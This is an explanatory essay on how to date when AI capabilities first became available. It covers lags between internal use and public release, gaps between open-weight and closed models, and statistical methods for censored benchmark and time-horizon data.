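A forecaster who wants a single estimate can draw a random date within each program's limits, record the earliest date and its program, and repeat this several thousand times. The results give a typical first date and the probability that each program was first.

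### Systems with no date at all

Epoch AI's database has only 13 records without a publication date, but this count understates the problem. Under the 2024 guide, reviewers had to fill in the publication date before accepting a new entry, so a system that nobody could date would have been left out.

The admiral software fills in a completely missing date only if the user supplies a limit. The same policy is sensible for dating AI systems, because the average date of other systems is weak evidence of when a particular one appeared. There is usually some evidence for setting limits.

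An archived web page is often the best evidence. If an archive saved a page on 14 March 1998 that offered a program for download, the program was public by then. The forecaster should use the day the archive saved the page, because the page's owner could have changed any date printed on it. An earlier copy of the page without the program is much weaker evidence that the program was not yet public, since the author may have released the program somewhere else first.

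If a version's release date is unknown, the dates of neighboring versions can help narrow it down, since version 4 normally comes after version 3 and before version 5. But developers sometimes fix an old version after releasing a new one, so 3.2 can be newer than 4.0. Some also skip numbers or start again under another name.

Citations can help set both the latest and earliest possible dates. If a paper published in 1997 describes a system's results, the system was public by 1997, unless its developers had shown the results privately to the paper's authors. If the system's manual cites an article from June 1996, the manual dates from June 1996 or later, unless its writer had an early copy of the article. The program itself may be older than the manual. Authors also revise papers and manuals, so it's important to check which edition contains the citation.

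If the manual was the program's first public record and the archived page also offers it, the program appeared between 1 June 1996 and 14 March 1998, or [1996-06-01..1998-03-14] in the Library of Congress notation. The midpoint is in late April 1997, with a standard deviation of about 188 days. That is less than twice the uncertainty of a year-only date, even though the program at first seemed undated.

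The alternative, dropping the undated systems, is harmless only if they resemble the rest, and they are often older. If age were the only difference, a straight-line trend would still be right on average, but much less certain. Dropping the older half of an evenly spread series almost triples the slope's margin of error. It is usually better to keep these systems, even if their estimated dates are wrong by a few months.

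Undated systems also tend to be obscure, and obscure programs may have been weaker. Suppose the famous chess programs of an early decade averaged 1,600 points, an equal number of obscure, undated ones averaged 1,400, and the programs of thirty years later, all dated, averaged 2,800. The true gain is 1,300 points. Leaving out the undated programs reduces the measured gain to 1,200, which makes the estimated rate of progress about 8% too low.

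Weak programs don't affect the frontier, so a forecaster who cares only about the best system at each date can ignore them, but that forecaster still has to consider strong programs that nobody noticed.

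## How far availability has preceded public appearance

Most appearance lags never become known. Where someone later disclosed when a capability began, the lag ranged from a few weeks to about sixteen years. Its length depended largely on why outsiders had not heard of the capability sooner.

### Secrecy

Public-key cryptography lets two people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in November 1976, along with a way for strangers to agree on a key in public. In April 1977, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, the first full encryption system of this kind, in a Massachusetts Institute of Technology memo.

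Both groups had unknowingly repeated work that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, was keeping secret. James Ellis had shown in 1970, while working there, that such encryption was possible in principle. Clifford Cocks came up with what was essentially RSA in November 1973, and soon afterwards Malcolm Williamson found the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a key. GCHQ disclosed none of this until December 1997.

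The lag for RSA was therefore 41 months, from November 1973 to April 1977. If no outsider had come up with the same idea, the lag would have been 24 years. Between 1977 and 1997, anyone dating the capability would have used the academics' date and had no reason to doubt it. But Cocks had only a method on paper, and GCHQ considered it impractical on the computers of the day. If T means the date of a working system that protected real messages, GCHQ may not have been first.

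Companies can also keep secrets for a long time. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, in 1990. Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed in 1994 that his team had known about it by 1974, about sixteen years before it was published. He said they were designing a cipher to resist it at the time, and had kept quiet after talking to the US National Security Agency.

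AI companies have had smaller secrets of this kind. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, writes in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026) that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, though he doesn't say how long before. These laws describe how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Shlegeris has also heard that when OpenAI was keeping secret its work on training models to reason step by step, it wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew about it.

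### Testing and commercial timing

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. Because OpenAI gave only the month in which training ended, the lag could be anywhere from 195 to 225 days. Shlegeris also puts it at about seven months, counted from the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model is awkward to use straight after pretraining, and OpenAI still had to teach GPT-4 to follow instructions. Seven months is therefore about right if the lag starts when OpenAI's researchers could first see how good the model was, but probably too long if it starts when they had something like the product.

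The lag for o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, is harder to define. OpenAI released it in September 2024, ten months after press reports about a precursor called Q*. Shlegeris counts this as ten months of secrecy, but the reports and the release concerned different systems. Q* reportedly solved school-level mathematics, and o1 could do much more. The lag for the basic method was longer than ten months, since Q* must have existed before anyone reported on it. OpenAI finished o1 some time after Q*, so the lag for o1's scores was shorter.

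Sometimes the only evidence is a passing remark. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and he didn't say which he meant. The lag from training to release was two to five months if he meant the June version, and six to nine months if he meant the October one.

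### Restricted release

Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the company announced it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company polled 130 people from its research teams in March, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Even so, 24 February is a good availability date for Anthropic's staff, because they were using the model for real work and not merely testing it.

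The announcement on 7 April included the model's test results but did not give the public access to it. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it wasn't making generally available. It restricted access because of the model's hacking ability, but said that its safety policy had not required this. Another company with the same model might have sold it to everyone in April, which would have made the public availability date two months earlier.

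From June, the US government also influenced these dates. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of a model called Mythos 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026). It had been on sale for three days when an export-control order on 12 June made Anthropic disable both models. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reported that the government let some trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 two weeks later and lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on future releases, according to a letter quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

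OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had a similar delay. OpenAI unveiled it in late June but, under government pressure, gave it only to selected partners until the public launch on 9 July. The Commerce Department approved that launch after a government testing center ran more tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government*. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called GPT-5.6 the first leading US model to clear a government access process.

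It is hard to say how long such a process normally takes. An executive order in June set up a voluntary 30-day review before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes that the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing. But by 26 June, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) was arguing that the government had in practice made approval compulsory, and the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 supports that view.

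The administration reportedly finalized the framework's details in early August and declined to publish them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). They were still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models the framework covered. Forecasters therefore can't just subtract 30 days from each launch date to allow for the review.

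A review does not always delay the public appearance date, P. The public heard about GPT-5.6 in late June, while its review was still going on. If companies start submitting models for review before announcing them, the review will delay P as well, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether a given review did so.

### Lack of effort

Sometimes a capability appears late because nobody has tried very hard. RSA is secure only because it is hard to factor a large number into its two primes. Researchers measure progress in factoring on a published list of challenge numbers. The record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, then was broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with an AI coding agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September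 with another.

The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips, and ran it on otherwise idle machines. Other organizations also had large numbers of graphics chips before 2026, so a determined team of programmers could perhaps have broken the record a year or more earlier. But it would have taken experts a lot of work for little reward, until agents greatly reduced the effort needed.

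Whether there was a lag depends on what counts as usable. If someone must have the adapted software running, T was probably only days or weeks before 3 September. If the chips and the original software only had to exist, T could be years earlier. How many years is unknown, because there is no record of a serious attempt that failed.

The previous long-standing public record, 768 bits, lasted from December 2009 to December 2019. Computers improved while both records stood, so a long-standing record is weak evidence that nobody could have done better.

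### Abilities found after release

People can also use a system for months without realizing what it can do. OpenAI released a new version of its language model GPT-3 on 15 March 2022. On 24 May, Kojima, Gu, Reid and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" raised the model's score on a set of arithmetic word problems from 18% to 79%. The model was the same, so anyone with access could have got the higher score 70 days earlier.

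The lag was shorter for people who had read a January 2022 paper by other researchers, which described a related trick of including a few worked examples in the prompt. These readers could have got much of the improvement from the new version on its first day.

Measured capability also depends on how much computation testers allow. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* put the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI model released in February 2026, at 3.1 hours on hacking tasks. Letting the model read and write up to 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) on the tasks it had failed raised this to 10.5 hours. The increase is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the paper's estimated doubling time of 5.7 months for recent models. A forecaster using the result from the lower token limit would therefore have expected a 10.5-hour time horizon around the end of 2026, although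 this model could already reach it. Some of the gain may come from the second try itself, since rerunning failed tasks can only raise the score.

When a user discovers an ability after a model's release, the delay differs from secrecy because the developer may not have known about the ability either. If a lab finishes a model in January and releases it in March, and a user finds a new ability in May, the lag is two months from release but four months from the model's completion. The developer's January tests would not have shown the ability.

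### Are lags now short or long?

By 2026, close observers of AI companies disagreed about how far ahead of the public the companies' staff were. Shlegeris thought the advantage had become small. He estimated that working inside a leading company would be about as useful to him as learning things two and a half months sooner. Company employees he asked gave a similar figure on average.

His main reason was that companies have little private information that matters for safety. He also doubted that employees still learned about capabilities much sooner than outsiders, and he put this down largely to competition. OpenAI's lead had shrunk, so it probably couldn't hold back a leading model for seven months again, as it had with GPT-4. Companies therefore tended to release models soon after finishing and testing them. Anthropic published test results even for Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't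 use, after 42 days of internal use (he said one month).

The figure of two and a half months covers everything he would find useful, and he thought the most important inside information was about how companies make their models safe. It is therefore not an estimate of the appearance lag.

*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from mid-2026, put the lag between the best internal and the best public models at three to six months. Its author said that before Mythos, using the best public model for a few extra weeks had not been much of a hindrance, but that at the end of June the public could not get the most powerful models at any price. The author expected lags to grow, mainly because the government would have more say in releases and would be slow, and because more capable models need more testing and safeguards.

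Lags could also lengthen for commercial reasons. Delaney and Acharya (2025) argue in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that a company whose model speeds up AI research has little reason to sell it to competitors. Shlegeris agreed that this could happen. If one company's AI systems helped it pull well ahead, it would be under less pressure to release them, and lags would grow again.

The main counterargument is that AI companies need their revenue to keep growing. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties* asked how they could achieve this without releasing better models. The author thought they might for a while, as more businesses adopted existing models, but gave only about a 10% chance that Mythos-level models would be the last generation sold widely.

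Later events supported parts of both arguments. The author had guessed that the public would get Mythos-level models within weeks, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. It had also released Fable 5.1 and 5.2 by early December, so wide releases did not stop. The government held up GPT-5.6 for about two weeks, less than many people had feared.

In July, Anthropic finished training one of the unreleased models in METR's November report, so that model had been private for at least three months by then.

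Outsiders learned that Mythos Preview existed 30 days after Anthropic's staff got it, and saw its test results after 42 days, so Shlegeris was right that they did not wait long for information. But the public waited 105 days to use any model of that class, which is within the range of three to six months.

A constant lag leaves public models further behind when progress speeds up. Anthropic says that the time horizons of AI models used to double every seven months and now double about every four. With a three-month lag, the best public model would have had 74% of the best private model's time horizon at the old rate, and 59% at the new one. *Model access for third-parties* shows a much larger gap, using a forecast of AI's effect on software research in which AI speeds up insiders' work by a factor of 1,700 in May 2029, but the work of people three months behind by a factor of only 84. That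 forecast may well be wrong, and the essay says that it probably overstates the gap for outsiders, who mostly do other kinds of work.

### People who need to download the model

Many people can't rely on a model that runs on its developer's computers. They may have private data, want to modify the model, or want to use it in ways the developer forbids. They need an open-weight model, which they can download and run themselves. For them, a capability becomes available when an open-weight model has it, usually some months after a closed model does.

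Epoch AI estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones in the first five months of 2026. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three months in an earlier analysis covering 2023 to October 2025.

Epoch AI used a generous test for catching up. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The gap was six months if the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI thinks its estimate of the gap may be too low, because open models do worse on private tests than on public ones and closed companies don't release all their best models.

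Estimates listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* show that the gap also depends on the task. In October 2026, the best open model was six to seven months behind on cybersecurity. In September, open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a somewhat lower figure for cybersecurity in mid-2026. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open model, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as closed models from February. On longer attacks against simulated company networks, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. The gap was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most open models of 2025. AISI gave less weight to the simulated networks because it had few of them. It also warned against using this result to predict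 how soon open models would match the large jump Mythos Preview made in April.

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones differ partly because they measure the gap on different days. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compares each open model, on the day its weights come out, with the closed model that first reached the same score. He finds that the gaps are mostly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. But the gap is smallest on release day and grows until a better open model comes out. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on its release and 93 days behind by 3 December, when there was still no better open model. Epoch AI's average includes the days between releases, so it should be higher than Raschka's for the same models.

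Even people who can download a model may not be able to run it. Mozilla used METR's time horizons to estimate that open models trail by 4.4 months, but only when they run on someone else's servers. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip scored 23 points below. Kimi K3, a leading open model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes. People with one good computer will have to wait longer for the capability of the best open model.

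The public got a Mythos-class model 105 days after Anthropic's staff did. If open models took another four months, people who rely on downloadable models would get one about seven and a half months after Anthropic's staff, and people with a single graphics chip would wait longer. This estimate is rough because Epoch AI's four-month average predates Fable 5's launch.

Government review may narrow the measured gap between closed and open models. The White House framework does not cover open models so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If the government delays each closed model's release by a month but does not delay open models, the measured gap will shrink by up to a month even if open developers have not improved any faster.

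### Capabilities shown before outsiders could use them

Companies sometimes show a capability publicly before customers can use it. With o3, customers waited 117 days, from December 2024 to April 2025. A forecaster should use the December date for when any company could do what o3 did, and the April date for when customers could.

The December date applies only to the version OpenAI showed then. ARC Prize, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, found that the version released in April scored 53% at its medium setting, compared with 76% for the December version. The two were different models, and the December runs used much more computing power. Epoch AI's data nevertheless lists 20 December as the April version's publication date. Plotting the April version's score at that date would mix up the two versions, as with Mythos Preview.

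OpenAI similarly announced on 19 July 2025 that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Delaney and Acharya noted at the end of August that OpenAI would not release the model for months. The contestants had sat the papers on 15 and 16 July, so the lag for solving those problems was at most four days. The model may have been good enough for a gold medal well before that. Because the contest is held only once a year, its results can't show when during the year a model became able to solve problems of that difficulty. The Ing Cup had the same limitation for Go programs.

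Developers of open models also announce them before releasing the weights. The analyst firm RedMonk found that this wait had generally grown, increasingly for commercial reasons, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 on the day it announced the model, but took 96 days for Llama 3.1.

In most of these cases the developer had a reason to announce early, such as impressing customers or getting ahead of a competitor. A company that regularly announces early has short appearance lags and long waits between announcement and access. If it stops announcing early, its models will seem to arrive later even though its staff get them as soon as before.

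### The known cases

The table lists the main cases. A lag is negative when the public saw the capability before the people in the second column could use it.

| Capability or system | Who could use it, and when | Public appearance | Lag | Source of the availability date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA encryption | GCHQ, on paper, November 1973 | April 1977 | 41 months | GCHQ's disclosure in 1997 |
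| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | 1990 | about 16 years | Coppersmith's account in 1994 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic in GPT-3 | anyone with access, 15 March 2022 | 24 May 2022 | 70 days | the model's public release |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI staff, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195–225 days | OpenAI's system card |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic staff, early 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2–9 months | a remark by Amodei in 2025 |
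| o1's basic method | OpenAI staff, by November 2023 | September 2024 | 10 months or more | press reports about Q* |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic staff, 24 February 2026 | 26 March (leak) or 7 April 2026 (announcement) | 30 or 42 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Factoring an 862-bit number | unknown | 3 September 2026 | unknown | none |
| o3 | the public, 16 April 2025 | 20 December 2024 | −117 days | OpenAI's release |
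| Olympiad gold-medal model | the public, no date by August 2025 | 19 July 2025 | negative | none |
| GPT-5.6 | the public, 9 July 2026 | late June 2026 | about −2 weeks | OpenAI's release |

We can't treat the average of these lags as typical, because the table includes a lag only if someone later disclosed the earlier date, and people disclose dates for their own reasons. GCHQ waited 24 years to disclose its date, while Anthropic published Mythos Preview's within weeks, in a document that also described the care it had taken.

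Recent lags also look short partly because the long ones have not ended yet. A version of this table made in 1990 would have left out GCHQ, whose work was still secret. Today's version may likewise lack capabilities that a company or government has kept secret since 2020. A few accidental disclosures suggest how much is hidden. Delaney and Acharya mention that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal language models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The leak showed that the models existed, but not when xAI's staff could first use them.

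## Capabilities known only to have arrived before, between or after certain dates

Since most lags never become known, forecasters usually have only limits on the date when a capability arrived. Medical statisticians have long used such limits to estimate how soon patients relapse or die. Their methods also work for AI if the forecaster treats crossing a threshold, such as a chess rating of 2,800, as an event.

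### Between the last failure and the first success

Suppose the strongest public chess program has a rating of 2,780 when it appears in March 2004, and the next leader appears in March 2005 with 2,830. Public programs therefore crossed 2,800 after March 2004 and no later than March 2005, so the date of the crossing is interval-censored.

The interval can be much wider for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, when the exam came out in 2020, and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). From those two scores alone, a forecaster could date the first 80% score only to within two or three years. Scores from models released in between would narrow the interval, but many benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) have few results. Only 51% of the 3,765 benchmarks in *Mapping global dynamics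 of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) had results from three or more dates.

The lower limit on the date a capability first existed fails if someone was keeping a stronger system private. Suppose the best public model narrowly failed a test on 1 September 2026 and a new public model passed it on 1 November. Public models then gained the capability between those dates. But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 and its two successors as better than any model the public has seen. Model 2 could therefore probably have passed the test when its training ended in July. The forecaster can say only that some model, public or private, was first able to pass by 1 November.

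### The first system or the moving frontier

The date when chess programs crossed a rating of 2,800 can mean either when the first program above 2,800 appeared or when the frontier, imagined as rising smoothly, reached 2,800.

In the chess example, the first public program above 2,800 appeared in March 2005. A year earlier the frontier was 20 points below 2,800, and it rose 50 points over that year. If it had risen steadily, it would have crossed 2,800 about 40% of the way through the year, in late July 2004. The first program's date is therefore about seven months too late as an estimate of when a smooth frontier would have crossed 2,800.

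If the ratings were unknown, the best guess would be the middle of the gap. A smooth frontier is equally likely to cross a threshold at any point between two regular releases, so on average the first system above it comes half a gap late. The appearance lag adds to this:

average delay = half the gap between releases + average lag.

With yearly releases and a three-month lag, the first public date is nine months late on average.

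The average delay is longer if releases are irregular, because a threshold is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one. With a release every 6 months, the average delay is 3 months. If the gaps instead alternate between 2 and 10 months, the average gap is still 6 months, but ten months in every twelve belong to a long gap, where the average wait is 5 months. The average wait in a short gap is 1 month, so the overall average is 4.3 months.

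The first system's date is the right one for determining what people could do at a given time, since nobody could use a 2,800-point program before one existed. The smooth frontier is more useful for extrapolating a trend, because it depends less on when a company happened to launch something. But it suits the CCRL chess list poorly, because that list has two jumps, and a smooth frontier would cross some ratings in months when no program had improved.

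### Combining many censored dates

A single crossing gives little more than a range of dates. If there are many similar events, such as models solving one benchmark after another, a forecaster can estimate how long such events usually take. Let F(t) be the probability that the event has happened by time t, measured from a common starting point such as each benchmark's publication. Each record's contribution to the likelihood is then the probability of what the forecaster observed.

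| Record | Type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Already solved at the first test, at time b | left-censored | F(b) |
| Unsolved at time a, solved by time b | interval-censored | F(b) − F(a) |
| Still unsolved at time c | right-censored | 1 − F(c) |
| Solved at exactly time t | exact | f(t), the rate at which F is rising at t |

Multiplying the contributions gives the *likelihood*, and the best estimate of F is the one that makes it largest.

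The method assumes that the timing of the tests is unrelated to when the event happened. Developers might break this assumption by testing a model only when they expect it to pass. A benchmark already solved at the first test would then usually have been solved just before it, and F(b) would give too much weight to earlier dates. If nobody has tried a benchmark since 2015, the last date in its record, c, is the date of that last attempt, even if the forecaster is writing in 2026.

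Most estimates assume a shape for F. The Kaplan–Meier estimator does not need to when every date is either exact or right-censored. *Too much information* (2022) applied it to programs that solve logic problems, because waiting for every run to finish would have taken too long. Whenever a problem is solved, the estimator multiplies the fraction still unsolved by 1 − d/n, where d is the number solved at that time and n is the number still unsolved and under observation just before.

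Turnbull's estimator extends the idea to left-censored and interval-censored dates. It gives each record one unit of weight, spread over the times that the record's limits allow. It starts with a guess at F, splits each record's weight in proportion to that guess, and adds up the results to get a new guess. It repeats these steps until the guess stops changing. Most of the weight for a benchmark solved sometime between years 1 and 3 will go to year 3 if other benchmarks tended to be solved in that year. However, the estimator can't determine how events are spread within a period that contains no record's limits.

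### Five benchmarks, then six

Suppose models solved three benchmarks after 1, 2 and 3 years, and two more are still unsolved after 4. The solved ones took 2 years on average, but this underestimates the time for benchmarks in general because it leaves out the two slowest. Counting those two as solved at 4 years raises the average to 2.8, which is still too low because both will take longer than 4 years.

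The simplest model that uses all five is the exponential, in which an unsolved benchmark has the same chance of being solved each year, however old it is. If the average time is m, then F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/m). A benchmark solved at time t contributes (1/m)e^(−t/m), and each unsolved one contributes e^(−4/m), so the likelihood is

(1/m)³ × e^(−(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4)/m) = (1/m)³ × e^(−14/m).

This is largest when m = 14/3, or about 4.7 years. The benchmarks spent a combined 14 years unsolved, and models solved three of them, which is one solution for every 4.7 years.

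Another way to get this answer is to keep re-estimating the missing times. *SATzilla* (2011) used Schmee and Hahn's version of this method to predict how long programs would take on logic problems. The first estimate here is the average of 2.8 years. Under the exponential model, a benchmark that has lasted 4 years should last another 2.8, for a total of 6.8. Using 6.8 years for each unsolved benchmark raises the average to 3.9. Repeating the step gives 4.4, and the average eventually settles at 4.7.

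The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 2.7 years, because it is based on only three solved benchmarks. It also depends on the assumption of an exponential distribution. In the Kaplan–Meier estimate, 20% of benchmarks are solved after one year, 40% after two and 60% after three. The median is therefore 3 years, close to the exponential model's 3.2, but the average can't be calculated because the data don't show what happens after year 4.

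A sixth benchmark might go untested until two years after publication, when a model solves it at the first attempt. It would contribute F(2), or 1 − e^(−2/m), and lower the estimated average to 3.7 years. Dropping it would leave the estimate at 4.7, and entering it as solved at exactly 2 years would give 4.0.

Turnbull's estimator splits the sixth benchmark's weight equally between years 1 and 2 because one other benchmark was solved at each. It puts 25% of solutions at year 1, 25% at year 2, 17% at year 3 and 33% sometime after year 4.

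### Are benchmarks falling faster?

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) counted a reasoning benchmark as solved when a model scored at least 80%. Models had solved nearly all the benchmarks released before 2025, and nearly all the unsolved ones were recent.

Averaging solving times over only the benchmarks solved so far would show a speedup even if there weren't one, because a benchmark released a year ago is included only if it was solved within a year. Suppose benchmarks have always taken between zero and four years to solve, with every time equally likely. The solved benchmarks released four years ago would average two years, and those released one year ago would average six months.

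*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that a benchmark's age and test set size were the most consistent predictors of whether it had saturated, meaning that it could no longer tell the best models apart. Older benchmarks have had more time to saturate, so the link with age doesn't show that they were easier.

AI models may never cross some thresholds. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, according to Lee, so a model can't score much above 93% without cheating. If "solved" meant 95%, MMLU would stay right-censored forever. The exponential model assumes that every benchmark is eventually solved, so it would treat MMLU as merely slow to solve.

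### How long computers took to pass people at chess and Go

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that computers took about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006, to get from beginner level to better than the best human. Both dates are upper limits.

A chart by Hans Moravec gives a machine a beginner's chess rating of about 800 in 1957, so AI Impacts dated beginner-level play to "1957 at the latest". Another chart, by L. Stephen Coles, shows a machine rated above 1,000 in about 1950. AI Impacts chose the later date partly to avoid exaggerating the width of the human range. The Chess Programming Wiki describes a program from about 1957 as the first complete chess program, which is some evidence that the date is close. But a date close to 1957 contradicts Coles's chart, and AI Impacts thought none of these sources very reliable.

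The 2006 date comes from the SSDF list, where Rybka 1.2 had a rating of 2,902, while the highest human rating at the time was Kasparov's 2,851. AI Impacts points out that Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 did not prove that the machine had the higher rating. It may have, though, so 1997 is still possible. The two sets of ratings also come mostly from games against different opponents, and if the scales disagreed by 50 points, the date when the best program's rating passed the best human's would move by about a year.

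The period could be longer than 49 years if it started earlier, or shorter if it finished earlier. Using Deep Blue for the finish gives 40 years, and using Coles for the start gives 56.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) keeps the inequality signs in its table. The first Go program was written in 1968, programs became better than beginners sometime before 1987, and they passed the best human in 2017. Grace concluded that crossing the human range took more than 30 years. Her dates also imply a maximum of 49 years, since no program could play at beginner level before the first program existed. The dates therefore allow Go to have taken as long as chess, at 49 years, although comparing that figure with Go's minimum of 30 would make Go look much quicker.

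The finish date for Go is also an upper limit. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games. As Grace reasoned, if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke, the October version would have won more than half. October is therefore a fairly safe latest date for passing the best human.

Progress beyond human level is right-censored, because programs were still improving when AI Impacts published these pages. The chess page's summary gives about 11 years for this stage, but the body text correctly gives at least 14, from 2006 to 2020. For Go, the summary gives 3 years and the table gives more than 3. Both periods end when AI Impacts stopped looking, so averaging 14 and 3 would not measure how long progress lasts after computers pass people.

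### Solver times beyond the limit

A date can also be exact while the score is censored. In her 2013 report on algorithms, Grace looked at programs for Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true and false values that make a logical formula true. Testers stop a SAT solver if it exceeds a time limit. These are some of the times, in seconds, that João Marques-Silva collected:

| Problem | 1994 | 1996 | 1998 | 2001 |
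|---|---|---|---|---|
| dubois100 | >3,000 | 11.85 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 2dlx__bug005 | >3,000 | >3,000 | >3,000 | 2.9 |
| c6288 | >3,000 | >3,000 | >3,000 | >3,000 |

If ">3,000" were replaced with "3,000", the second problem would show no progress from 1994 to 1998 and then a thousandfold speedup by 2001. The speedup was at least that large, but the earlier lack of progress may not be real. The time could have fallen from a million seconds to ten thousand, and both would have been recorded as ">3,000". The third problem would show no progress at all, and we can't tell whether there was any.

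Grace plotted these times together with a second set, which had a limit of 1,800 seconds. She plotted timeouts as 1,800 and noted in the caption that the solvers didn't solve those problems in that time. Someone who copied the points without the caption would mistake the time limits for measured solving times.

In her analysis of SAT competitions, she instead treated timeouts as infinitely long. She could include them in medians, which depend only on the order of the times, but left them out of average rates of progress. This stops changes in which problems are solvable from directly affecting the averages, but it probably understates progress. The time needed for a problem that goes from timing out to being solved may have fallen enormously, and times for harder problems generally fell faster in her data. They fell by 24% a year for industrial and handcrafted problems that initially took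 more than 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that took less than one second.

### METR's 16-hour limit

A SAT solver that reaches its time limit has no recorded solving time, but METR's method still produces an estimate for a model with a time horizon above 16 hours. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. If a model solves most of the longest tasks, the curve may not fall to 50% until lengths at which METR has few or no tasks. The estimate then depends mainly on the assumed shape of the curve.

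That shape is not always right. METR's standard method assumes that tasks get steadily harder for AI each time the time humans need doubles. Fithian and Drew Nguyen found that difficulty hardly rises as human time goes from 2 to 30 minutes. Nobody can check the assumption for tasks longer than any METR has tried.

The estimates were already uncertain before METR posted its warning in May 2026. According to Lee, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The hardest tasks took people about 30 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

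Scores this uncertain also make it uncertain when a threshold was first crossed. Opus 4.6 may or may not have passed a ten-hour threshold. A model recorded only as "above 16" hours counts as neither a success nor a failure at a 24-hour threshold.

### How a ceiling flattens a trend

Suppose the true time horizon doubles every four months, and METR tests a model at each doubling, with true values of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours. If a forecaster records everything above the 16-hour limit as 16, the values become 4, 8, 16, 16 and 16. A straight line fitted to their logarithms gives a doubling time of eight months, so progress seems half as fast as it was. SAT timeouts flatten the trend at the early end, where the recorded times are shorter than the real ones.

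Dropping the last two models gives the right answer here only because the invented scores lie exactly on the line. Real scores scatter around it. Near the ceiling, dropping models that reach the maximum score removes those that did unusually well and keeps those that fell below the line, so the estimated trend is still too flat.

A better method is the *tobit model*, named after the economist James Tobin, who developed it in 1958. Suppose the logarithm of the time horizon follows the line a + bt, with normally distributed scatter of standard deviation s. A measured score contributes the usual probability density. If a score is known only to exceed a ceiling with logarithm c, it contributes

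1 − Φ((c − a − bt)/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is the probability that a model released at time t would score above the ceiling. A model recorded as "above 16 hours" can then pull the line up but not down. The tobit model still assumes that the trend continues in the same way above the ceiling, so it can't detect a change that happens entirely out of range.

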